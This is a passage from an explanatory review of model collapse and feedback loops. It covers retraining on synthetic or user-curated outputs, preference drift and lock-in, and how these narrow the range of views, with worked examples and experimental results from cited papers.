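| Everything so far, including the original data | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

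In the last row, the new batch in round *n* makes up 1/*n* of the data, so its error has a weight of 1/*n*² in the total. The weights add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression.

These results concern average error, which can stay low even when rare things are lost. When the same team trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer had glasses or accessories. The language results are also limited because the models were tiny by current standards, and even the "real" data came from models, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on accumulated data can end up worse than a model trained on real data alone.

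Accumulation also doesn't remove a model's lean toward likely answers. In the 80–20 example, if each model raises the odds to the power 1.1 and the developer keeps all the data, the pool stands at about 84 to 16 after ten generations, compared with 97 to 3 without accumulation. The majority's share still keeps rising, because real text is an ever smaller part of the pool and each new batch overstates that share.

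### Eight definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions in use, which they sort into three loose families.

| What changes | Definitions of collapse |
|---|---|
| Error on real data | A catastrophic rise; any rise at all; a rise without limit |
| Shape of the model's output | Variance shrinks toward zero; whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together; rare real data disappear; output appears that no real data support |
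| Value of more data | The relation between error and the amount of training data changes |

Researchers have disagreed about whether the same result was collapse. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original team called this collapse because they counted any rise in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who counted only a rise without limit, took it as evidence that accumulation had prevented collapse.

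The definitions of model collapse that matter most for opinions are the loss of rare data and the loss of clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that under realistic training, average error will not rise sharply but models will lose some rare data and some clusters, though they don't know how much or how fast. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are not neutral about the prediction on average error. Their prediction that models will lose rare data and clusters is more persuasive because it runs against their general scepticism.

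*Position* (2026), a different paper with the same short title, is about communities with little text online. Marginalized viewpoints and minority dialects are already rare in the data, so they are the first to disappear. It also warns that the filters developers use to remove synthetic text can discard unusual human writing. A developer who filtered heavily to avoid collapse could therefore lose the same views.

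### Models that learn from one another

Most of this research examines one model and the successors trained on its output, but a developer who crawls the web collects text from many models.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, gave two copies of a language model a shared set of books and different private data, with science questions for one and school mathematics for the other. In each generation, the copies trained on a mixture of their original data and text that both had written. The researchers ran the experiment for 15 generations on three small models, such as the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

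When half of the data were synthetic, each copy got better at the other's subject. The science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's loss on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Their losses on their own subjects barely changed. With no exchange, both got worse at the other's subject. When all the data were synthetic, they still learned from each other but got worse at their own subjects. The mathematics model's loss on mathematics rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

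The copies also became more alike. Vu and colleagues turned the models' answers into vectors and measured how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical. With half the data synthetic, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on the science prompts and from 0.50 to 0.64 on the books. Without any exchange, it fell slightly on the science prompts but still rose on the books, which both copies used for training. So each model came to cover a wider range, but the two became more similar to each other. A person who consulted only one model might meet more ideas than before, while a public that used both would find less variety between them. The study measured the similarity of text in general, not people's opinions, so how far this applies to views is a guess.

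*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that a model becomes more fragile when its synthetic data come from a few sources instead of many. But synthetic data do not always make models more alike. One of the most divergent models in *The One-Word Census* had synthetic reasoning traces in its ancestry, so how a developer makes and uses such data also matters.

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, treat models as points in a network, with an arrow from one to another when the second learns from the first. A source is stable if it never updates, like a fixed body of human writing or a frozen model. They define collapse as a model's error growing without limit, over endless rounds, relative to the error that the same amount of natural data would have given. They prove, for linear regression and a broad class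 of other estimators, that a model collapses exactly when information can reach it from some model that no stable source feeds, directly or through other models.

In one of their examples, three models train only on one another's output, and all three collapse. A fourth model trains mostly on natural data but takes a little text from one of the three, and it collapses too, however large its share of natural data. By contrast, a model that trains entirely on synthetic text is safe from collapse if the model that wrote the text learns only from stable sources.

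The condition is less alarming than the example suggests, because a group of developers with no human text at all would be unusual. If one of the three closed-off models starts to take a fixed share of its data from the natural source, every model in the network has a path from stable data, and none collapses. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly models collapse or which views they lose on the way.

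### How much real text is enough

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, the source of last section's recursion, has a version for language models that does give the speed. Let λ be the *synthetic share*, the fraction of each round's training data that the current model wrote. The rest is fresh text from a real source that never changes. Write $P^*$ for the proportions in the real text and $P_t$ for those in the model's output. A model that fits its data perfectly reproduces the mixture, $(1-\lambda)P^*+\lambda P_t$, and subtracting $P^*$ gives

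$$P_{t+1}-P^*=\lambda\,(P_t-P^*)$$

Each round keeps a fraction λ of the starting model's remaining error, where λ is the synthetic share of the training text. After five rounds, 3 percent of the error remains at λ = 0.5 and 59 percent at λ = 0.9. Any constant share of real text above zero eventually removes the error. The error also vanishes if the real share shrinks slowly, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but if it shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its starting size.

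The formula assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it leaves out chance losses and any lean toward likely answers, and describes only how an initial slant fades. This is why it implies that the model never changes at λ = 1, which seems to contradict the collapse experiments.

Keeping old data makes the starting error fade more slowly. Suppose that in every round the developer adds equal amounts of real and synthetic text to a pool and trains on the whole pool. If the pool began at the size of one round's additions, 34 percent of the starting error remains after ten rounds. Training each time on a fresh half-and-half mixture of real and synthetic text would leave 0.1 percent. In the long run, the number of rounds must quadruple to halve the error in the pool. Keeping old data limits random error in the accumulation experiments, but it also preserves old slants. This does no harm if the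 pool started with a fair record of human writing.

Adding back the lean toward likely answers changes where the process settles. With an 80–20 public, a power of 1.1 and half of each round's data real, the majority's share of the training data settles at 82 percent. With only a tenth of the data real (λ = 0.9), it settles at 93 percent. Real text prevents the slide to near-unanimity, but the minority remains permanently underrepresented, more so at higher λ.

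*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training loop can approach perfect accuracy even if most of the outside answers are wrong, provided that the developer can tell which are right. Very little outside help may therefore be needed where answers can be checked, but opinions on road charges can't be checked against a correct answer.

### Human text that echoes a model

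All of these results depend on the real text being independent of the model, and text that a person typed may not be. *The One-Word Census* notes that people who write with an assistant take up its most common answer and publish it, so the model influences later training data even if no developer trains on its output directly. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that synthetic text had entered human annotation work through crowdworkers by 2023.

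The next calculation is an illustration that comes from no published source, and its 40 percent is invented. Suppose a developer measures λ as 0.5, because half of the new text is machine-written and half comes from people. Suppose also that 40 percent of the text from people repeats the current model's views in their own words, in the same proportions as the model gives them. That text makes up 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the training data. The effective synthetic share is therefore

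$$0.5+0.4\times0.5=0.7$$

The developer expects 3 percent of the starting model's error to remain after five rounds, but 17 percent remains. Getting the error below a tenth of its starting size takes seven rounds instead of four. When the calculation includes the model's tendency to favor likely answers, the majority's share of the training data settles at 85 percent instead of 82.

As long as the other 60 percent of people's text stays independent, the echo makes correction slower and less complete but doesn't prevent it. The echo probably varies between subjects, as the feedback strength *b* does, and a single figure for the whole dataset would hide that variation.

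### When the writers' own views have moved

In that illustration, the writers repeat the model's output but keep their opinions. If the model were withdrawn, they would go back to writing what they think, which $P^*$ would still describe. But if reading that output changes their minds, $P^*$ itself moves, as the signal did at the end of the last section.

Suppose 60 percent of the public favours road charges, and 80 percent of the first model's answers do. In each round, people's views move a tenth of the way toward the model's, and the model learns from the usual mixture, with no lean toward likely answers. At λ = 0.5, the public and the model meet at 63 percent in favour. At the effective share of 0.7, they meet at 65 percent, because the model moves toward the public more slowly and people spend longer reading its slanted answers. Both figures come from the last section's formula for the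 meeting point, with 1 − λ in place of the signal strength *s*.

The narrowing is worse when the model also leans toward likely answers. One example has an 80–20 public, a first model that has learned the split correctly, λ = 0.5 and a power of 1.1. When people's views stayed fixed, real text kept the majority view at 82 percent of the training data. If people's views also move a tenth of the way toward the model's answers each round, the majority's share of the public reaches 83 percent after ten rounds. It then keeps rising toward unanimity, because the model is always slightly more one-sided than the people it learned from, and their views keep moving toward its answers.

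That conclusion assumes that nothing else pulls opinion back. People have experiences, interests and friends that a model doesn't control, and even a modest constant pull toward their original views would stop the climb below 100 percent. The calculation still shows that a steady supply of text from people protects the range of opinions only to the extent that those people would have held the same views without the model. Writing from before the model's release meets that condition, but it gradually goes out of date and contains nothing about questions that have arisen since.

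## Retraining on outputs that users have chosen

In the collapse experiments, a model's text went back into training whether or not anyone liked it, but in practice users often choose among outputs first. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that JourneyDB, a public dataset of generated images, contains only pictures that users enlarged. Someone who asks an assistant for two drafts of a letter about road charges and sends one of them makes the same kind of choice. Researchers call this *curation*. It can narrow the range of views even if the model makes no sampling errors and does not favour likely answers, because the views people pick become more common with each round of retraining.

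How much curation narrows the range depends on whether the people choosing all share one fixed preference, belong to groups with different fixed preferences, or come to prefer whatever the model shows them.

### One round of choosing

Let $p_t(x)$ be the share of the current model's answers that express view *x*. The model writes *K* answers independently and a user picks one, with a chance proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward *r(x)* measures how much users like the view. This is *Luce's rule*, and for two answers it is the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then trains the next model on the picked answers alone. If the model fits them perfectly,

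$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H_t(x),\qquad H_t(x)=K\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=2}^{K}e^{r(x_j)-r(x)}}\right]$$

where $x_2,\dots,x_K$ are the rival answers, drawn from the same model. The fraction, averaged over the possible rivals, is the chance that an answer expressing *x* wins. Multiplying by *K* compares that chance with the 1/*K* of a blind pick, so *H* is a win rate adjusted for chance. A view with *H* above 1 gains share.

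Suppose 60 percent of the model's answers favour road charges, the rest oppose them, and the reward users assign to favourable answers is 0.2 higher. Shown one answer of each kind, users pick the favourable one 55 percent of the time. With two answers per request, a favourable answer is paired with another favourable one 60 percent of the time, and users pick it in half of those pairs. It is paired with an opposing one 40 percent of the time, and users pick it in 55 percent of those pairs. Users therefore pick it 52 percent of the time overall, so *H* is 1.04 and the share of favourable answers rises from 60 to 62.4 percent.

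With many candidates, the sum in the denominator is close to its average, so *H* is approximately $e^{r(x)}$ divided by the mean of $e^{r}$ over the model's answers. Each round then multiplies the odds between the two views by $e^{0.2}$, about 1.22. After ten rounds, the odds are $1.5\times e^{2}$, about 11 to 1.

| Rounds of retraining | Percent in favour, two answers shown | Percent in favour, many answers shown |
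|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 62 | 65 |
| 5 | 71 | 80 |
| 10 | 81 | 92 |
| 20 | 92 | 99 |

A preference so slight that users choose against it 45 percent of the time thus turns a 60–40 split into 92–8 after ten rounds, and the effective number of opinions falls from 1.96 to 1.33. The view that users prefer comes to dominate, even if it was less common at the start. If users had preferred the opposing answers by the same 0.2, the split would have reached 50–50 after two rounds and 83–17 against charges after ten, so the range of views would have widened before it narrowed.

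This loop has the same effect as preference training, though it needs no reward model and no record of the answers users didn't choose. Ferbach and colleagues show that, with many candidates, *t* rounds produce the same model as one run of preference training with a penalty weight of 1/*t*. In the earlier example of raters split 60 to 40, a weight of one tenth pushed the favoured answer to 98 percent. Ten rounds of the loop, starting from an even split and with the same reward gap, also bring it to 98 percent.

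### One preference that everyone shares

Ferbach and colleagues assume that all users share one fixed reward and prove that the model ends up producing only the best-rated answers. With many candidates to choose from, each round of retraining raises the average of $e^{r}$, where *r* is the reward, by its old variance divided by its old average. The average therefore rises as long as any two answers the model produces have different rewards. It can't exceed the value for the best-rated answer, so the increases and the variance must both shrink to zero. With *K* candidates, the guaranteed rise is (*K* − 1)/*K* times as large, which is half for pairs.

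In the limit of repeated retraining, all the answers that tie for the top remain, in their original proportions to one another. If users judged answers about road charges only on clarity, and each view had equally clear versions, the views would keep their shares.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that such neutrality is fragile. Ferbach and colleagues started with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each round the model produced 50,000 images, a simulated user kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the reward was the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The class proportions still became steadily more uneven, because the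 classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Readers who reward confident prose could have the same effect if writers on one side of a question tend to sound surer.

Real data limit the collapse. As before, λ is the synthetic share. The rest of each round's data is *reference data*, drawn from a fixed source that the current model did not produce. Because no answer can win more than all its contests, *H* never exceeds *K*. If λ is below 1/*K*, it follows that no view's share can ever exceed

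$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-K\lambda}$$

times its share of the reference data, provided that the first model matched those data. This is equivalent to the bound that Ferbach and colleagues prove, which they state as a distance between distributions. With pairs and λ = 1/3, no view can more than double its share. Their test at that synthetic share kept the ten classes roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

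The favourable view settles at a higher share when more of the data are synthetic. In the 60–40 example with many candidates, fixed preferences and a 60–40 reference source, it settles at 64 percent when half of the data are synthetic and at 83 percent when nine tenths are.

### Groups with different favourites

When 55 percent of choices favor one option, everyone may share a slight preference for it and choose a little randomly, or the public may be split into two camps that never change their minds. The single-preference theorem assumes that everyone shares the same preference.

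Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, model differences between raters as random noise around a common reward. They draw the noise separately for each answer, so a rater who dislikes one argument against road charges is no more likely to dislike the next. Disagreement of this kind averages out, and retraining only on the answers raters pick still leads the model to the answers with the highest average value of $e^{r+\text{noise}}$.

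That average favours answers that divide people. When there are many candidates, an answer whose noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 does as well as one that everybody likes half a point more, because a few enthusiasts raise the average more than the same number of critics lower it. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, with reference data mixed in, retraining converges to the same limit from any starting model if λ is below 1/*K*, which is half for pairs and a quarter for sets of four.

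Camps need a different model. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, use two reward functions. Each choice follows the first with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*, so *q* can stand for the first group's share of users. With many candidates, a view's share grows by the factor

$$q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{Z_1}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{Z_2}$$

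in each round, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the current averages of $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$. The averages protect minorities. When a group's favourite becomes rare, the group's average falls, and each choice it makes raises the favourite's share by a larger factor.

The proof has two steps. The paper assumes that this factor stays below a fixed number less than 1 for everything except the two groups' favourites, so all other views die out at a steady rate. It then limits how much each group can help the other's favourite by accident. If each group likes the other's favourite less than its own by a gap Δ, the leakage factor is about $e^{-\Delta}$, and the first group's favourite ends up with a share between

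$$\frac{q-e^{-\Delta}}{1-e^{-\Delta}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{q}{1-e^{-\Delta}}$$

As Δ grows, both ends approach *q*, so a 60–40 public gets a 60–40 model.

If there are only two views, we can solve the update exactly. The table compares the solution with the theorem's range for a public in which 60 percent prefer road charges. We calculated the solution and the next table ourselves from the published update rule.

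| Gap Δ between own and other favourite | Theorem's range for the majority view (percent) | Exact limit (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no guarantee | 100 |
| 0.5 | no guarantee | 91 |
| 1 | 37 to 95 | 72 |
| 2 | 54 to 69 | 63 |
| 3 | 58 to 63 | 61 |

The minority view remains only if Δ exceeds ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is 0.41 here. The views of people who mildly oppose road charges would disappear from the model's answers, while those of people who strongly oppose them would keep almost their full share.

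The number of answers users see matters as much as how strongly they prefer one over another. Falahati and colleagues prove their results for many candidates and show that the error from using only *K* of them shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\log K/K}$, which is not small when users choose between two answers.

| Answers shown | Limit for the view of 60 percent of users (percent) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
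| 3 | 80 |
| 4 | 68 |
| 10 | 60 |

When users choose between two answers, repeated retraining leaves only the majority's view, however strongly the minority prefers its own. A pair that contains one view twice gives the user no choice, and when a pair contains both views, 60 percent of users pick the majority's. The recorded picks are what they would be if everyone shared one mild preference, and the outcome is the same. Longer lists help minorities because their members can find a rare favourite among many answers. Developers usually collect votes on pairs, so minorities have the least protection in the format that supplies most of the data. The outcome would be different if a developer fitted a reward model to the votes instead of training directly on the winners, and it would depend on the penalty weight described earlier.

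The assumption that everything else dies out can also be wrong. For example, a public might be split evenly between two answers, with each group rating its own favourite one point above the other's. A third answer proposes road charges with a rebate for poorer commuters. If both groups rate this compromise more than 0.62 points above the other group's favourite, it gains share in every round and eventually replaces both favourites.

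Falahati and colleagues call their limit fair because it is a weighted *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two groups' gains, each raised to the power of that group's weight. But they compare only mixtures of the two groups' favourites. In such a mixture, group 1's gain is proportional to its favourite's share α and group 2's to 1 − α, so the weighted product is proportional to $\alpha^{q}(1-\alpha)^{1-q}$, which is largest at α = *q*. A compromise that both groups rate at 0.7 would give each group more than the average of 0.5 it gets from an even mixture.

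Their first experiment shows this kind of collapse. They trained a simple model of points on a plane, using points picked according to two rewards, each centred on a different spot. The model kept both clusters when the spots were far apart, but collapsed to a region between them when the spots were less than about 2 units apart.

In the second experiment, Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 design with rewards for different classes. We can convert the entropies they report into an effective number of classes, which ranges from 1 to 10.

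| Preferences applied | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|
| One only | 1.0 |
| Two, mixed 20–80 | 1.1 |
| Two, mixed 30–70 | 1.0 |
| Two, mixed 40–60 | 2.2 |
| Two, mixed 50–50 | 3.0 |
| Three, equal | 3.9 |
| Four, equal | 5.3 |
| Five, equal | 5.4 |

Adding equal preferences clearly helped and also brought the images closer to real photographs. But the uneven mixtures fit the theorem badly. A 30–70 mixture of two classes would have an effective number of 1.8, but the trained model produced almost only one class. Falahati and colleagues call this partial collapse toward the dominant preference. In the two-view calculations, it could happen when preferences are too mild or the choice sets too small, but we can't tell from the reported numbers whether either was the cause. The even mixture is therefore a favourable case, and real publics are seldom split evenly.

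In a third experiment, this time on text, Falahati and colleagues retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, under two preferences for different answer lengths, again weighted equally. The further apart the preferred lengths were, the more varied the answer lengths remained.

### Preferences that follow the model

In the models so far, users' preferences stay the same in every round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them change. It describes each answer by a list of features, such as tone or topic, scaled to length 1, and describes users by one preference vector *w* of length at most 1. The reward is the inner product of the two, so it lies between −1 and 1. Users choose by Luce's rule with the reward multiplied by a *sharpness* τ. Given two answers whose views have no features in common, users who fully prefer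 one view pick it 73 percent of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3 percent of the time at τ = 5. After each retraining, the preference moves a fraction *k* of the way toward the average features of the new model's answers.

In the original 60–40 example, if users' preferences match the model's mixture, their reward gap at sharpness 1 is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If preferences stay there, ten rounds with many candidates bring the model's outputs to 92 percent in favour. If preferences move a tenth of the way toward the model each round, the gap grows as the model becomes more one-sided, and ten rounds bring its outputs to 97 percent.

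Drift can also change which view wins. Suppose the model again starts at 60–40 in favour of road charges, but users lean slightly against them, with a reward gap of 0.05. If that preference is fixed, the opposing view overtakes in the ninth round and eventually takes over. If it drifts by a tenth each round, users come to favour charges after three rounds, and the model's favourable share dips to 58 percent before climbing toward 100. The model ends up giving users the view they prefer in both cases, but in the second, the first model's outputs determined which view that was.

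Wei and colleagues prove that when the training data consist entirely of model-generated answers that users picked, any answer can be a fixed point, where the model produces only that answer and users prefer it. They also prove *lock-in* for an answer that starts with a large enough advantage. Near such a fixed point, the leading answer has a higher reward than every rival, so each round of retraining cuts the rivals' odds by at least a fixed factor. As the rivals become less likely, the model's average features move toward those of the leading answer, which keeps users' preferences close to it and preserves its lead.

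The theorem requires a large initial advantage. If the answers have no features in common and sharpness is 1, the leading answer must already make up more than 87.5 percent of the output with many candidates, or more than 95 percent with two. Users must also already prefer it almost exclusively. Under these conditions, the theorem shows little more than that an answer that already makes up nearly all of the output will eventually make up all of it.

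In the experiments, lock-in happened from much weaker starting positions. Wei and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, with 10,000 candidate images and 5,000 picks in each of 20 rounds. They set sharpness to 5, made choice effectively unlimited, and had preferences move 1 percent of the way per round. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent of the output to over 95 percent, and cats likewise came to dominate when users preferred cats. With GPT-2 trained on news stories, sport passed 90 percent after ten rounds. Most settings were run only once, but three repeats with another type of image model ended within a percentage point of one another.

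The experiments support the predicted direction of change far better than the predicted speed, which the formula greatly overstates. The formula predicts that the share of aeroplanes rises from 10 to 94 percent in one round at sharpness 5 and in five rounds at sharpness 1. The real model needed most of 20 rounds at sharpness 5 and stayed close to balanced at sharpness 1. Wei and colleagues attribute such differences to models not fitting their training mixture exactly, and GPT-2 did not produce balanced topics even when it trained only on balanced reference data.

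Faster drift did not always speed up the narrowing. When users' preferences moved 30 percent of the way toward the model's outputs each round, lock-in took longer, because the model was balanced at the start and pulled users away from their strong initial preference. Once aeroplanes gained a lead, users' preferences shifted toward them and the narrowing resumed.

### How much reference data the guarantee needs

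Reference data can prevent lock-in. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough of it, the model and its users converge to one resting point whatever their starting positions. The method is the one Perdomo and colleagues used for repeated retraining, applied to the model and its users together. The condition on the synthetic share is

$$\lambda\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}\left(2+e^{2\tau}\right),\qquad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

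Here $L_p$ limits how much a difference between two models can grow in one round of choosing, and $L_w$ does the same for a difference in preferences. If preferences are fixed, the condition simplifies to λ$L_p$ < 1.

At sharpness 1, $L_p$ is about 139 and $L_w$ about 109, so the guarantee holds for synthetic shares below 0.72 percent with fixed preferences and below 0.28 percent with drifting ones. At sharpness 5, the value in the main experiments, the guarantee with drifting preferences requires a share below about one part in ten billion, so a training set of 5,000 images could not contain even one synthetic image. A second proof in the paper, for continuous features, gives half the stated $L_p$, which raises the limits at sharpness 1 only to 1.4 and 0.35 percent.

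These limits are so low because the proof assumes the worst case at every step. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that developers can use larger shares in practice. To see how much larger, suppose there are two views with no features in common, the reference data is split evenly between them, and there are many candidates. Suppose also that one view has a small lead and users' preferences match the model. One round of choosing multiplies the lead by 1 + τ/2, and mixing in the reference data multiplies it by λ. If the product is below 1, the lead dies away and the even split is the only resting point. If it is above 1, the lead grows until the model settles on one side or the other. When users choose between pairs, each round of choosing multiplies the lead by 1 + τ/4 instead.

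| Sharpness τ | Proven limit on λ, drifting preferences | Actual limit, many answers shown | Actual limit, two answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 percent | 67 percent | 80 percent |
| 5 | about 1 in 10 billion | 29 percent | 44 percent |

The guarantee is correct but far stricter than necessary. Even so, sharp choices lower the actual limit on the synthetic share to levels that a developer might plausibly use. At sharpness 5 with half the data synthetic, the model and its users settle at 73–27 in favour of whichever view led early, although the reference data are split evenly.

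Wei and colleagues ran their experiment from two different starting preferences, with a synthetic share of 10 percent. The class proportions stayed close to even in both runs, which they took as support for a single resting point. But this result was nearly guaranteed. Reference data made up 90 percent of the mixture and covered ten classes equally, so if the model fits its data, every class stays between 9 and 19 percent whatever users prefer. Preferences also had little time to converge. If the difference between the two groups of users shrank by 1 percent per round, 82 percent of it would remain after 20 rounds.

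In runs that started with a preference for aeroplanes, the aeroplane share of the output stayed below 50 percent when 20 percent of the data were synthetic, settled around 50 percent when half were, and approached 100 percent when 80 percent were. Solving the paper's equations for ten classes with no features in common, at sharpness 5 and with half the data synthetic, gives one resting point where all classes are equal and ten others where a single class has half the output. A public that started out preferring cats could therefore end up with output that is half cats, and the reference data would not erase the difference.

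A simpler guarantee holds for any synthetic share λ. As long as the model fits its training mixture, a view's share of the output never falls below 1 − λ times its share of the reference data, however users choose and however their preferences change. With half the data synthetic, a view at 7 percent of the reference data keeps at least 3.5 percent. Wei and colleagues use the same idea to interrupt the loop, choosing reference data that keep rare classes above a target.

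### Users who differ and also drift

Real users probably differ from one another and change over time, but none of these four papers analyses both together. Falahati et al. and Zhao et al. keep preferences fixed. Wei et al. write down equations for several groups that share one model, but leave the analysis to future work, including the question of whether the groups' preferences would converge or stay apart.

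When all groups drift at the same rate in the equations, each group moves a fraction *k* of the way toward the same model in each round. Every round therefore multiplies the difference between any two groups by 1 − *k*, whatever the model produces. At *k* = 0.01, the difference halves after 69 rounds, or about 14 years at five updates a year. At *k* = 0.1, it halves after about seven rounds.

Preference drift removes the separation that protects minorities when preferences are fixed. Suppose that 60 percent of users fully prefer road charges, 40 percent fully oppose them, sharpness is 2 and there are many candidates. Without drift, the model settles at 63–37. With *k* = 0.1, its favourable share is 71 percent after five rounds and 93 percent after ten. By then the group that opposed road charges is almost exactly indifferent, so asking its members what they want would no longer recover the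 lost view. A developer who checked after two rounds would find 63–37, the split expected if preferences were fixed.

The groups merge in these equations because they all see the same model and nothing else moves their preferences. If each group used an assistant trained on its own members' picks, the groups could stay apart or move further apart, as the copies tuned on Democratic and Republican feedback did. If friends, news or experience kept pulling people back toward their original views, the difference between groups would shrink but not to zero, and the minority view would survive if the remaining gap were large enough. The outcome depends on how large *k* is compared with those other influences, which experiments on people can begin to measure.

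## Simulated loops with language models

The equations in the last section assume that each model reproduces its training mixture exactly. Real models don't, so researchers have also simulated the loop with language models. Some studies retrain a model repeatedly on its own text, while others keep the model fixed and simulate the people who consult it. Both kinds need a baseline, because one ordinary round of post-training already narrows a model's answers considerably.

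### What one round of post-training removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this loss of diversity through Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They had 13 versions each write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and code to contested questions. They turned the answers into vectors and measured the average difference in meaning between them.

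The versions belong to three lines, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. The developers trained the Think and Instruct lines first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. For the RL-Zero line, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

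| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct both end with about a third of the base model's diversity, but they lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the training data, since Think's examples came from only two other models and Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model that had just lost 62 percent of its diversity, and it recovered a median of 40 percent of that loss. Further training on broader data can therefore partly reverse a narrowing.

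The 16 answers to a prompt amounted to about 3.4 different ones before post-training and about 1.8 afterwards. This count is the exponential of an entropy, like the effective number of opinions. The Think line lost 78 percent of its diversity on PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, many of them about values and controversies. The wording of answers stayed as varied or became more varied, so someone comparing two answers by eye could miss the loss.

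Some of this loss is welcome because post-training also removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38 percent of the loss remained on a programming benchmark and 83 percent on a test of following instructions. A question such as whether to charge drivers has few plainly wrong answers, so more of the loss there is probably a loss of views.

These measurements concern the answers a model gives by default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, asked whether a model trained toward one side of a question can still express the other when a user requests it. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side only, using questions about everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group. With supervised fine-tuning, the models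 soon chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions, including those about work and family, which the training data had left out.

With more training, the models also became worse at giving the opposing answer on request. To test whether the models were unwilling or unable, Dierking and colleagues asked them which of the two answers expressed the requested view, and the models usually could no longer tell. Fine-tuning on these recognition questions alone restored much of the ability and mostly preserved the models' default answers. In free-form writing, the ability lasted longer but eventually declined too.

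This experiment shows how a model that defaults to a narrow range of views could affect the feedback loop. If an opponent of road charges asks for the best case against them and gets a weak one, or the case in favour, that person has no good answer to pick, rate or repost. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show how far any commercial assistant has shifted.

### News stories over three rounds

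In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained models on political text the models had generated. Their data were American news articles from 2012 to 2018, labelled as coming from left- or right-leaning outlets. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 passages and then had it continue the openings of other articles. In each of three further rounds, they trained the next model on 5,000 of these continuations.

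Wang and colleagues reduced the share of left-leaning openings from 40 to 22 percent over the three rounds to represent users who leave because a model serves them badly. As a control, they trained other models on real articles with the same changing shares. They tested every model on 1,000 articles, half from each side, and a separate classifier judged whether each continuation leaned right. The table gives the percentage judged right-leaning. In the "continued" runs, each new model started from the previous one, and in the "restarted" runs, each started from the base model.

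| Round | Own text, continued | Real articles, continued | Own text, restarted | Real articles, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| 1 | 63.3 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 68.1 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 59.8 | 64.9 | 60.9 |

In the continued runs, the right-leaning share rose by 15.5 points on the models' own text and by 3.9 points on real articles, so most of the rise came from training on synthetic text. In the restarted runs, the rise on synthetic text had almost stopped by the third round and was only 4 points larger than in the control. The range of leanings narrowed only a little. With two categories, the 15.5-point rise, from 55.9 to 71.4 percent, lowers the effective number of leanings from 1.99 to 1.82.

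In the paper's text, 3,000 of the first 5,000 passages leaned left, but in its table of datasets, 3,000 came from the advantaged group, which is the right. The table is probably correct, because it fits the schedule, in which the left starts at 40 percent.

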